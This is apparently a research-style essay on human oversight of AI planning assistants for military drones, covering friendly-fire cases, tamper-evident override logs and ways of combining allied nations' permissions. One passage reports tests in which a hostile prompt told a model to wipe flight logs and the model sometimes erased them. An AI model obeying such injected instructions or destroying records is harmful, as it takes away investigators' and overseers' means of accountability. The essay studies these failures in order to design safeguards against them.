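The British recommendations were the most practical for mission planning. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He or she also wanted cockpit warnings for every kind of transponder failure. The inquiry called for closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

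The U.S. Defense Science Board asked for a fix to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing and more control for operators. It was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4 even though many exercises had shown that it performed poorly. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive added that air-defence controllers needed to be able to talk directly to aircraft. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures.

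The fixes did not work at once. The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested it along with a proposed fire coordination centre in the battalion's command post, which, if successful, would take over the decision to shoot from two people in a van. According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements were still far too common during the test, as were the dropped tracks and lost connections that cause them. The test unit's training had gone badly, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed to these problems. Ten years later, Hawley (2017) still held in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

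The assistant could apply the British lessons before and during each flight. It would mark the range of nation B's air defences as a hazard on the map and route the drone through agreed corridors. After take-off, an allied station would query the drone's transponder. If the transponder didn't reply, the drone would stay out of range of nation B's air defences until the battery's crew confirmed by voice that they knew about it.

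### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Allied air defences shot down American aircraft again in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters on the night of 1 March, Washington time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

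The official record still doesn't explain the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no further details. Unofficial accounts disagree about who fired. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles and hit all three jets. Laird's opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames air-defence operators with a cluttered radar picture. CENTCOM's phrase "air defenses" could refer to either.

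A broken transponder could explain the loss of the Tornado, but the three jets over Kuwait are unlikely to have had the same fault at the same moment. It is more likely that they shared a problem, such as using codes the Kuwaitis did not have, or that the shooter never sent a query, but only an inquiry could establish the cause.

The Congressional Research Service's list also includes at least 45 lost MQ-9 Reaper drones. It does not show how many, if any, were lost to friendly fire, so the war provides no usable friendly-fire rate for drones.

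In December an F-16 went down off Oman, and the pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the initial review who believe another American fighter shot it down. CENTCOM says the cause is under investigation. *Iran nói máy bay F-16 Mỹ bị chính lực lượng Mỹ bắn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that a retired Romanian naval officer had told Al Jazeera that friendly fire was very unlikely because these aircraft always know each other's positions. If the initial review is right, sharing positions was not enough to prevent friendly fire even within one air force.

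### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have described shooting at or jamming drones that turned out to be their own. Most small drones carry no military transponder, and a soldier who hears one overhead has only seconds to react. The evidence is plentiful but mostly anecdotal, and no official count appears to be public, so the rate is unknown.

In a larger case, Ukraine's air force confirmed in May 2023 that it had shot down one of its own Bayraktar TB2 drones over Kyiv after losing control of it. The gunners knew the drone was Ukrainian and destroyed it because nobody could steer it, so a map showing its exact position as a friendly aircraft would not have changed the outcome.

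Jamming needs an additional check because it can harm a drone that everyone has identified correctly. If nation B's patrol carries a jammer against attack drones, the jammer could cut the link to nation A's drone as it passes overhead. The patrol's headquarters would have to tell the planner which frequencies the jammer blocks, how far it reaches and when the soldiers may switch it on. The checker could then keep the drone out of the jammer's range, or hold the flight until the patrol agrees to leave the jammer off.

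## How overrides are recorded so that later changes show

An authorised person can end a friendly-force hold and let an attack go ahead. If the missile then hits nation B's patrol, investigators will want to know who ended the hold, what that person could see, and whether anyone has edited the record since. The assistant's fourth constraint therefore requires a tamper-evident log, which lets investigators detect later changes and deletions.

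Armed forces already keep records of targeting decisions, and computer scientists know how to make a log that reveals later changes. No force has published such a log for a planning assistant, so the design below combines an early military proposal with civilian research.

### Four kinds of override

A person overrides the assistant by setting aside a recommendation, a warning or a hold. Changing the software's rules can have the same effect, so the log must record those changes too.

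| Override | Example at the bridge | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | The officer refuses a proposed orbit and asks for another | The person who would use the recommendation, alone |
| Dismissing a warning | The crew accepts a route that leaves little spare fuel | The person responsible for that risk, alone, with a reason |
| Lifting a hold | An attack plan goes ahead although the patrol may be too close | The person whom orders name, plus a second person if the risk falls on someone else |
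| Changing a rule | The hazard distance drops from 400 to 200 metres | The rule's owner and an independent approver, never the crew in flight |

The log should record both acceptances and rejections, and rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If a rejection needs a written reason and an acceptance needs only one click, the logging process will push busy officers towards the machine's advice.

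When a hold protects nation B's patrol, the second person should be someone responsible for the patrol, such as nation B's liaison officer. Each of the two needs their own credential, so that one officer with two passwords can't fill both roles.

A rule change can do more damage than lifting a hold. With a hazard distance of 400 metres, a two-minute-old position report put the attack on hold unless the patrol was more than 690 metres away. If someone cuts the hazard distance to 200 metres, the same check gives:

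50 + (2 × 120) + 200 = 490 metres

The patrol's last reported distance was 620 metres, so the plan now passes without a hold for anyone to override. One edit to the rules could remove dozens of holds this way, so a second person should approve each new version, and every log entry should record which version was in force.

The ban on the assistant itself using force should have no override in the mission interface. A hurried officer or an intruder with a stolen password could use one. People who want to attack already have the separate release channel, so an override would only add a way for the software to fire. A military that wanted to end the ban would have to rebuild the system, and the US military would also have to seek senior approval for an autonomous weapon.

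### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Ronald Arkin's team designed an early system for recording who takes responsibility for an override. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" that works alongside Arkin's ethical governor. They built part of it, mainly the steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and a date of training, and the software checks them.
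2. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The operator reads and accepts each obligation to fire.
4. The operator does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the training date.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, one person could stop an attack at once. To permit an attack the governor had blocked, two authorised people would have to send separate coded messages in the right order, and neither message could come from the robot's own launch platform. The operator would first have to tick off every rule the attack might break. The software would then log the override and notify lawyers in the US military as well as international authorities.

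Arkin and colleagues allowed for this second kind of override because the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders facing an "imminent catastrophe" may have to break the laws of war. But they wrote that it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared the other kind to a big red button marked "don't shoot".

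Their formula for combining the two kinds has a flaw. It uses a single override switch, which reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Override switch | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Locked |
| Do not fire | On | May fire |
| May fire | Off | May fire |
| May fire | On | Locked |

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator turns the switch on to stop it. A bus then arrives, and the governor withdraws its own permission. If the switch is still on, the second row applies and the weapon may fire. The requirement for two people might prevent this in a finished system, but the formula does not. A safer rule would be:

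may fire = governor permits AND nobody has ordered a stop

The log should likewise record "stop" or "permit", since "override on" can mean either.

Arkin and colleagues expected that notifying lawyers immediately would make operators think harder before an override, but their paper does not test this. In its one experiment, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The experiment did not show whether those displays change anyone's decision, and an operator who must tick twenty boxes may stop reading them.

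### What an entry should contain

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots and other machines that act in the world, proposes a minimal record for each action. It links the proposed action to evidence about the machine's state, the active constraints, the decision and any fallback. An override entry also needs details about the person who made it. If nation A's captain and nation B's liaison officer lifted the friendly-force hold, the entry might contain:

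| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:11:20 by the control station's clock, last corrected at 13:55 |
| Identity and role | The captain, duty mission commander; nation B's liaison officer |
| Data shown | Patrol 620 metres from the truck, report two minutes old; image of each person's screen |
| Versions | Planning model 4.2; friendly-force rules 17 |
| Recommendation | Hold, because the patrol could be within the hazard distance |
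| Decision | Hold lifted for this plan only, until 14:15 |
| Reason | Patrol confirmed by radio that it is behind a ridge |
| Outcome | See later entries |

The outcome needs its own entry because nobody knows it at the time of the decision, and in a tamper-evident log, filling in a blank later would show up as an alteration.

"Data shown" should record what was on the screen and when the person opened it. After the Minab strike, such a record would have shown what the people who approved the target saw, but not why the analyst's note about the school was missing.

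A version number is useful only if investigators can recover what it refers to. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, give every rule a logical form, a plain-language description and a flag that shows whether it is active. A force could archive all three for each version. For changes to the model, *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a framework that makes a tamper-evident entry each time developers retrain a language model or remove something from it. Some processors can also prove cryptographically that a machine is running a particular, unmodified program, which would confirm that version 4.2 was in use.

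### Why a model's explanation is not enough

An officer may ask the assistant why it recommended an attack position and get the answer that the position gave the best view of the bridge. The log should keep that answer, labelled as model output. It is weak evidence of why the assistant recommended the position, because the model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation.

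Investigators can check much of the explanation for a recommendation by running the archived model again on the same data, removing one input at a time, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the recommended position stays the same without the camera data but moves when the weapon's range changes, the explanation that the position was chosen for its view was probably wrong.

A model's reports about the mission call for the same caution. In their tests of DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke judged each flight from the aircraft's own data instead of the model's account. One hostile prompt told the model to wipe the flight logs "so this flight leaves no record", and in some simulated trials the model erased the onboard logs. The server kept a separate audit log of every command, including those it refused. A planning assistant should therefore have no tool that can write to, edit or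 delete its own log, and the gateway that controls plans should write the entries.

### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

A hash function turns any data, from a word to a video, into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

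A log becomes a chain when each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The four entries below record an attack on a launcher at the bridge. The hashes are invented, and they are shortened because a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| i | Entry | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:11:05, checker puts the attack on hold | a41c |
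| 2 | 14:11:20, captain and liaison officer lift the hold | 7e90 |
| 3 | 14:11:50, engagement authority approves the attack | c25b |
| 4 | 14:12:10, weapon operator fires the missile | 19f3 |

Suppose the missile injures members of the patrol, and someone deletes entry 2 to make it look as if the engagement authority ignored the hold. When an auditor recalculates the chain, entry 3 now follows entry 1, so the auditor computes H(a41c, entry 3) and gets e86d. The log still shows c25b, so the auditor can tell that something is missing or altered.

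A more careful forger would recalculate every later hash. The third entry would then carry e86d and the last one, say, 50a7. This shorter chain would be consistent, so nobody could detect the deletion from the log alone. But if an ally's headquarters had received the hash 19f3 at 14:12, the new ending would not match it. A chain therefore protects against tampering by its own administrator only if someone else holds a recent hash.

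### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature connects an entry to a person. The captain signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone signed the entry with the captain's key, though that could have been a thief.

The computer that keeps the log should also sign the latest hash, so that the signature proves which computer issued it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that this computer may be untrustworthy. After every new event, the computer must sign a commitment, which is a hash that covers the whole log so far. Auditors collect these commitments and can demand proof that a particular event is in the log and that a newer commitment covers everything an older one did.

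The proof about older commitments reveals a rollback, in which the logger returns to an earlier point and starts a new branch that omits an unwanted entry. A dishonest logger could also show nations A and B different branches, so auditors have to compare the commitments they receive.

With a simple chain, these proofs are large. To prove that a random event belonged to a log of 80 million, a logger would have to send about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach cut this to about 3 kilobytes with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains at the top, called the root. For the four entries at the bridge:

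root = H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) )

To prove that e₂, the lifted hold, is in the log, the logger supplies H(e₁) and the combined hash of the last two entries. The auditor hashes e₂, combines the result with H(e₁), combines that with the other supplied hash, and compares the final hash with the signed root. The auditor does not need to read the other three entries.

In a log of four entries, a proof contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's version can need up to twice as many hashes because its proofs also include the path to the newest entry.

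The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates issued without permission. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, confirms that the system uses the trees Crosby and Wallach describe. A military log cannot be public, but a force could give the log's root to outsiders without revealing the entries.

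The log exposes later changes only if auditors check it. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of commitments, since a logger who cheats regularly will almost certainly get caught. If auditors check 5 percent, a logger who tampers with 100 commitments has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, chance of escaping, but one who tampers with a single commitment has a 95 percent chance. Someone may want to hide only a single lifted hold, so auditors should check every override.

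### What a tamper-evident log can miss

Suppliers often call such logs "immutable", which usually means only that tampering will show. An administrator can still wipe the disk. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent such deletion and rely on copies kept elsewhere to preserve the data.

If the captain phones the crew and tells them to ignore a warning, the order never enters the log, and the chain still appears intact. The gateway can reduce such omissions by logging each override first and acting on it only after a second computer confirms receipt, so that an override that permits something has no effect without a record. The software should carry out a stop immediately and log it afterwards, so that a logging failure such as a full disk never keeps a missile armed.

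A forger can also delete entries from the end of the log. If entries 3 and 4 in the example are deleted, the remaining two still form a valid chain, and the loss can be detected only if someone else has a later hash. The gateway should therefore send its latest hash to an outside party every few seconds, and immediately after anyone lifts a hold.

The chain can show that an entry was changed later, but not that it was false when written. For example, the captain could write that the patrol confirmed its position by radio when nobody called. The liaison officer's signature makes it harder to record a false entry, and a recording of the radio channel could expose one.

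### Drones out of contact and wrong clocks

A drone that loses its link has to keep its own log. It can start a separate hash chain at the beginning of the flight from the ground log's latest hash. While the link works, each status message includes the drone's newest hash and its number of entries. When the link returns, the ground station checks the drone's chain against the last hash it received and adds the new entries to its own log. If the drone crashes out of contact and nobody recovers it, the entries after its last message are lost, but the ground log shows when the gap began.

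If an enemy captures the drone, they may also get its signing key. The drone can limit the damage by deriving a new key after each entry and erasing the old one. The enemy could then forge entries from the time of capture onward, but not earlier ones.

A chain proves the order of entries but not their times. Suppose nation A's clock is 30 seconds slow. Nation B sends a new patrol position at 14:12:00, and the captain reads it and lifts the hold ten seconds later. Nation A's log records the lift at 14:11:40. An investigator comparing the two logs would conclude that the captain acted before the update arrived. Each entry should therefore include the time on the device, the time a second computer received the entry, and the size of the last clock correction. Jamming or false satellite signals can disturb clocks as well as positions, so a correction of several seconds should have its own entry.

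Outside parties who hold the hash provide a further check. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing a commitment at fixed intervals, for example in a newspaper. If an entry is missing from one published commitment and present in the next, it must have entered the log between them. If nation A sent its hash abroad every minute, nobody could backdate an approval by an hour.

### Secrecy and retention

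An override log would be valuable to an enemy because it contains patrol positions, camera images and the conditions under which a force overrides its own warnings. Crosby and Wallach leave secrecy to encryption. A force can keep the video in a protected store and put only its hash in the log, which is enough to detect a swapped file. A hash alone does not hide a short field. If the field can contain only "approve" or "reject", anyone who has its hash can hash both words and see which matches. Adding a secret random number to the field before hashing prevents this.

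A logger can also delete old data without breaking the log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, users flag important events, and the logger can delete the rest while proving that it has kept every flagged event. In a Merkle tree, the hash of an entry can remain after its contents are deleted.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the records' contents. Inquiries into strikes can take months, as the one into Minab did. A force that deleted its records of routine route changes after a month might later find that one of those changes had put an armed drone in position for a disputed strike. The safest rule is to keep all of a mission's records for as long as its most serious event requires, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports harm.

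### What armed forces require

The Pentagon's ethical principle for AI most relevant to records is "traceable," which calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These mostly concern how developers build a system. The 2023 declaration on military AI has a similar guideline, according to the 315th Airlift Wing. An office could meet both with good design files and still have no record of who dismissed a particular warning.

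The principle's future is uncertain. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the Pentagon's 2026 AI memo, the source of the "any lawful use" contract terms, as ordering the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The order gives the office a reason to rewrite the guidance that puts the principle into practice, though it does not cancel the principle.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note says the ministry must assure its staff, Parliament and the public that it is adopting AI safely and responsibly. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises related guidance for suppliers, which recommends "model cards" that give teams an auditable record of each model, and "system cards" that describe the risks of the whole system and its surroundings. These cards would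 help an investigator learn what version 4.2 of a planner could do and where it was known to fail, but the investigator would still need an override log to connect that version to the captain's decision.

### The SINT Protocol and other proposals

Civil software projects specify the log in much more detail. Pashkov (2026), in *SINT Protocol*, a preprint, describes a gateway between language-model agents and the machines they control, drones included. It puts every request into one of four tiers and records it in a SHA-256 hash chain. The project's SINT Protocol code repository also sets a retention period for each tier:

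| Tier | Example | Approval | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a sensor | Automatic | 30 days |
| Prepare | Save a waypoint | Automatic | 90 days |
| Act | Move a robot | Review | 180 days |
| Commit | Take an irreversible step | A person, or several if the operator chooses | 365 days, longer under a legal hold |

These tiers do not fit an armed drone well. Saving a waypoint needs no approval, but a waypoint can put the aircraft in a firing position, and its record may disappear after 90 days. Nation A would have to move any route change that affects an attack into a higher tier.

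The repository's claim that no action can complete without a log entry holds only for requests that pass through the gateway. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, SINT supports isolating the network but doesn't enforce it, so an agent with another route to the autopilot could act without being logged. SINT's developers test their own software. According to the preprint, nobody has yet validated it on a real robot, and frequent approval requests could overburden operators.

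Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to recording overrides. The SINT gateway responded within 5.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of trials, although it kept its data in memory during the test. DroneServer's durable log writes took about one millisecond each, but its log has no signatures, which Ramos Silva and Burke list as a limitation.

A newer description of SINT, on the software directory Glama, is closer to military planning. It adds signed records of a mission's scope, the operator's authorisation and what happens when someone aborts, "without selecting targets or generating effects". That matches the assistant's first constraint, but the evidence is the developer's description, not a test result.

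Other proposals address particular gaps:

- *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the receiver of an action sign the receipt. At the bridge, the autopilot would sign each route it received, so the planner could not hide one by failing to log it.
- The Delegation Receipt Protocol, a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, has the user sign the permitted scope, the time window and a hash of the instructions before the agent starts work.
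- *Proof of Execution* (2026) puts the authorisation, the action's effect and its history into one record, from which an investigator could reconstruct what happened.
- Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a common format for evidence about each decision. A beta version appeared in September 2026.

Receipts from the receiver look the most useful for a planning assistant because they do not depend on the planner's own software to report what it did. If the autopilot holds a signed receipt for a route and the gateway's log has no matching entry, investigators know that someone bypassed the gateway or removed the record. An order the captain gives by phone would still leave no receipt, so the force would also have to record its voice channels.

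## How allied nations combine different rules, data limits and records

When a captain from nation A and a liaison officer from nation B jointly lift a friendly-force hold, they answer to different governments. Those governments may have different rules about how far an officer can rely on AI, what allies may do with shared images, and who may read the log afterwards, and a planning assistant that serves both countries has to follow both sets of rules.

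### What Britain, NATO and Australia require

| | Published wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets (2022); "appropriate human oversight" (JSP 936, 2024) | Whether a person must approve each target |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility (2021, revised 2024) | How each member applies the principle |
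| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls (March 2026) | What an officer must do with an AI recommendation |

The Cove calls the British, NATO and American formulations "siblings". All three rest on the same law of armed conflict but imply different procedures, training and records. At the UN expert talks in September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, went further and called for "meaningful human control".

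Australian commanders who deploy with allies work in practice to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool, according to an article in The Cove. In the article's scenario, a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a strike has to ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article proposes flagging any recommendation that comes from a partner's model or a recently updated one. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. The article also suggests that Australia consider a new legal review when a supplier updates or replaces the model.

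### Whether Britain will let AI select targets

In late May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, ministers were re-examining the principle that humans always choose targets, and some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described this as a plan under consideration to lift a requirement, and said other NATO countries were having the same debate.

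British policy was less strict than these accounts suggest. Under the 2022 document, human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A missile that searches a defined area for one type of vehicle could meet that requirement, and Carns said some British missiles already find and strike targets this way. He therefore had reason to say his remarks fitted existing policy.

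The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* calls Carns's two statements contradictory. They are compatible if human approval is normally required and removed only as an exception, but Carns did not say who could remove it or when.

Making human involvement optional would change Britain's stated position. In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no state should. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could strain the law governing responsibility and civilian protection.

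Britain has not adopted the change in any published policy. The government began reviewing its regulations for uncrewed systems in February 2026, and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by August. In November, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Resisting a treaty would keep the option open, but it doesn't show that Britain has decided to use it.

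The United States may move in the same direction. Its revised targeting doctrine states that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", as The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports. An ally therefore cannot tell from a phrase such as "human involvement" whether a person approved a particular target. Before a joint mission, nations A and B should ask each other whether a named person must approve each target before anyone releases a weapon.

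### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency bought Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. NATO said it acquired the system six months after stating the requirement. It listed the uses as targeting, planning, combining intelligence and following events on the battlefield.

The Maven contract was for NATO's own headquarters, and each member decides separately what its national forces use. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine *Expert*, instead describes the system as entering service with NATO countries that year. If a headquarters nominated a target in Maven and sent it to nation A's drone, nation A's rules would still apply.

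Little is public about the system's controls. NATO's AI principles include traceability and the ability for people to switch systems off, but NATO has not published the system's access rules, its error rates or how it handles national caveats (limits that countries place on the use of their forces or data). Outsiders cannot tell whether the software enforces these caveats or staff have to remember them.

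### National caveats and red cards

In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council approves rules of engagement for the whole force. Each country may apply stricter rules to its own forces, but not looser ones. An allied commander can give tasks to another country's aircraft, but that country's government keeps ultimate command and can withdraw the aircraft.

Many countries send a "red card" holder to the coalition's air headquarters. This officer, usually with a lawyer's advice, checks each task against national law and policy, and can withdraw the country's aircraft or other assets from an attack.

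Caveats can restrict the sharing of images as well as the use of aircraft. In March 2007 the German parliament approved sending Tornado reconnaissance jets to support the NATO mission in Afghanistan. The mandate allowed Germany to share their images with the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation only when the NATO mission or the safety of its troops required it.

NATO officials told Amnesty International that during the alliance's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, a member could refuse a target given to its aircraft, and commanders could then pass the target to another member. A political veto could stop the whole alliance from attacking a target. President Jacques Chirac said that bridges in Belgrade were still standing because France had opposed bombing them.

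A red card does little good if its holder lacks information. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside devastated the neighbourhood. By most accounts, at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch red card holder did not stop the attack. In January 2025 a Dutch commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information.

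The pace of AI-assisted targeting would make such checks harder. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If one in ten involved nation B and its red card holder took three minutes over each, the work would fill 15 hours a day:

(3,000 / 10) × 3 / 60 = 15

Nation B would need at least two red card holders and lawyers to advise them. RUSI recommends aligning allies' targeting policies and procedures as well as their software, partly to keep two countries from striking the same target.

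### A rule for combining permissions

No force has published software that combines national permissions for a planning assistant. The design below applies the red card's logic to each action the assistant proposes:

available = nation 1 permits AND nation 2 permits AND … AND nation n permits

The list covers every nation whose aircraft, weapon, data or territory the action would use. A missing answer counts as a refusal, and only the nation that placed a hold can lift it. "Available" means only that a person may consider the action.

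Each nation would sign its own file of permissions, and nation A's staff could read the part that concerned them but could not edit it. The file should state whether each refusal applies only to that nation's forces or to the whole coalition, since both kinds occurred in Kosovo. If nation B withdraws only its own aircraft, the commander may ask for a new plan without them, but a new plan does not help if the coalition has agreed that nobody may attack the bridge.

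A person, not the assistant, should decide whether to leave out a nation's contribution, and the log should record the decision. Software that tried every combination of aircraft and data until one passed would be working around an ally's objection.

It can be hard to list every nation involved in a drone mission. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had autonomously locked on to the wrong facility. If a drone can choose its own target, the list should therefore include countries it could reach by mistake.

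The country that supplies the software may also be able to stop the mission. British policymakers worry about an American "kill switch", according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). In September 2026, Britain signed a new AI partnership with the United States to help their forces work together, which may make Britain more dependent on American software. If a supplier's government could disable the assistant, nation A would need to know that before take-off and have another way to plan.

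### Nation B's imagery at the bridge

In this version of the bridge case, the side view at 14:09, which shows launch tubes, comes from a small drone flown by nation B. Nation B lets allies use its imagery for surveillance and to protect people, but not for attacks. Nation A's armed drone took off from an airfield in nation C, which permits attacks on launchers.

| Proposed action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Result |
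|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the truck in view | Permits | Permits | Permits | Available |
| Warn troops near the bridge | Permits | Permits | Not involved | Available |
| Designate the truck using the side view | Permits | Refuses | Permits | Hold |
| Seek a new side view with nation A's drone | Permits | Must say whether its image may guide the search | Permits | Hold until nation B answers |

The last row is difficult because information spreads. If nation B's image tells the crew where to look, the new picture depends partly on the old one. Software can track this by giving each new product the combined source list of everything used to make it:

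sources(new image) = sources(camera) ∪ sources(cue)

The symbol ∪ means the two lists are joined. The new image therefore carries nation B's restriction, unless nation B allows its data to guide another sensor. If the rule is too broad, almost every product will eventually carry somebody's restriction, because analysts combine many sources.

Britain will face this problem as it connects its systems. The UK government's *DIP Four Page Summary* sets aside £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors and weapons with the people or systems that make decisions. Commandos tested an early version in Norway, and a military official told Janes (2026) that an improved one would follow by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that may supply decision-making software for its Asgard targeting programme, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two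 dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports. The ministry could require all of these products to keep source lists and restrictions attached to the data.

Nation B's caveat should never prevent someone from stopping an attack. If nation B's image showed pipes, nation A would have to use that information, because the law requires attackers to call off an attack on a civilian target. But this exception reveals some of the restricted information. Suppose nation B's liaison officer checks every image and speaks up only when the target looks civilian. A deputy who knows this can take the officer's silence as evidence of a launcher. Nation B has to decide whether to allow its information to be used that way.

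### The cost of the strictest rule

At the bridge, nation B's hold on the image deprives nation A of its best evidence that the launcher is real. The remaining evidence is one overhead view, and only about 15 percent of labels based on such views are right on this road. If the deputy waits, the launcher could fire on nation B's patrol. Nation B could release the image for this one decision, or agree before the flight that its ban does not apply when the launcher threatens its troops. The rule for combining permissions also preserves the patrol's right of self-defence.

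The cost grows with the number of allies. If five nations each permit 90 percent of proposed actions, and their objections are unrelated, all five will permit only 59 percent:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In practice, nations' objections overlap. Several countries would refuse to attack the same hospital, for example, so the loss should usually be smaller. Staff can estimate it before an operation by checking likely missions against each nation's permissions. They may find that nation C's airfield cannot support half the planned attacks, and move the drone before anyone depends on it.

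Governments sometimes keep caveats secret, for instance to hide a disagreement or a special-forces team. The officer at the bridge would then see a hold without a reason, and might mistake it for a software fault and try to get around it. The screen should at least identify the hold as a national restriction and list a contact who can discuss it. For example, it could display "data-use hold: call nation B's liaison officer". If even nation B's involvement is secret, a coalition officer whom both nations trust could take the call.

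### Warning of troops without revealing who they are

Secrecy has caused gaps in coalition planning before. In NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign, American commanders put stealth aircraft and cruise missiles on a separate, American-only tasking order, so NATO's order did not list every aircraft and missile in the air.

Nation B can warn of a patrol without identifying it by sending a keep-out area. To hide the exact position, it shifts the centre of the area by a random distance of up to s. It also has to enlarge the area so that the patrol stays protected until the warning expires:

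R = s + e + vT + h

Here R is the radius, T is how long the warning lasts, and the other letters have the same meaning as in the friendly-force check: e is the position error, v the patrol's greatest speed and h the hazard distance. With a shift of up to 500 metres and a ten-minute warning, the radius is:

500 + 50 + (2 × 600) + 400 = 2,150 metres

With an exact position ten seconds old, the protected radius was 470 metres. The anonymous warning covers about 21 times as much area, so it would put the attack at the bridge on hold even when the patrol was far enough away to pass the check based on its exact position.

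Nation B could instead keep the positions on its own computer and answer yes or no when nation A asks whether an area is clear. But repeated questions can reveal the patrol's location. If each answer halves the possible area, eight answers narrow 100 square kilometres to about 0.4. Nation B should therefore limit the number of questions, accept only those about fixed map squares, and record who asks. It could also add false keep-out areas, although these would put some safe plans on hold.

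### Shared identity and shared records

The gateway that controls plans must recognise officers from both countries. Each nation can issue its own credentials, and the others can agree to trust them. NATO's Federated Mission Networking, a framework for connecting national systems, provides a basis for this. A credential should state the officer's role as well as rank. A captain in most armies is a junior officer with the NATO code OF-2, whereas a naval captain is usually a senior officer with the code OF-5, so a rule that let "captains" lift holds would give that authority to officers of very different seniority.

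Each nation should also keep a signed copy of the log's latest hash. Nation A could then delete an entry undetected only if both allies lost or falsified their copies.

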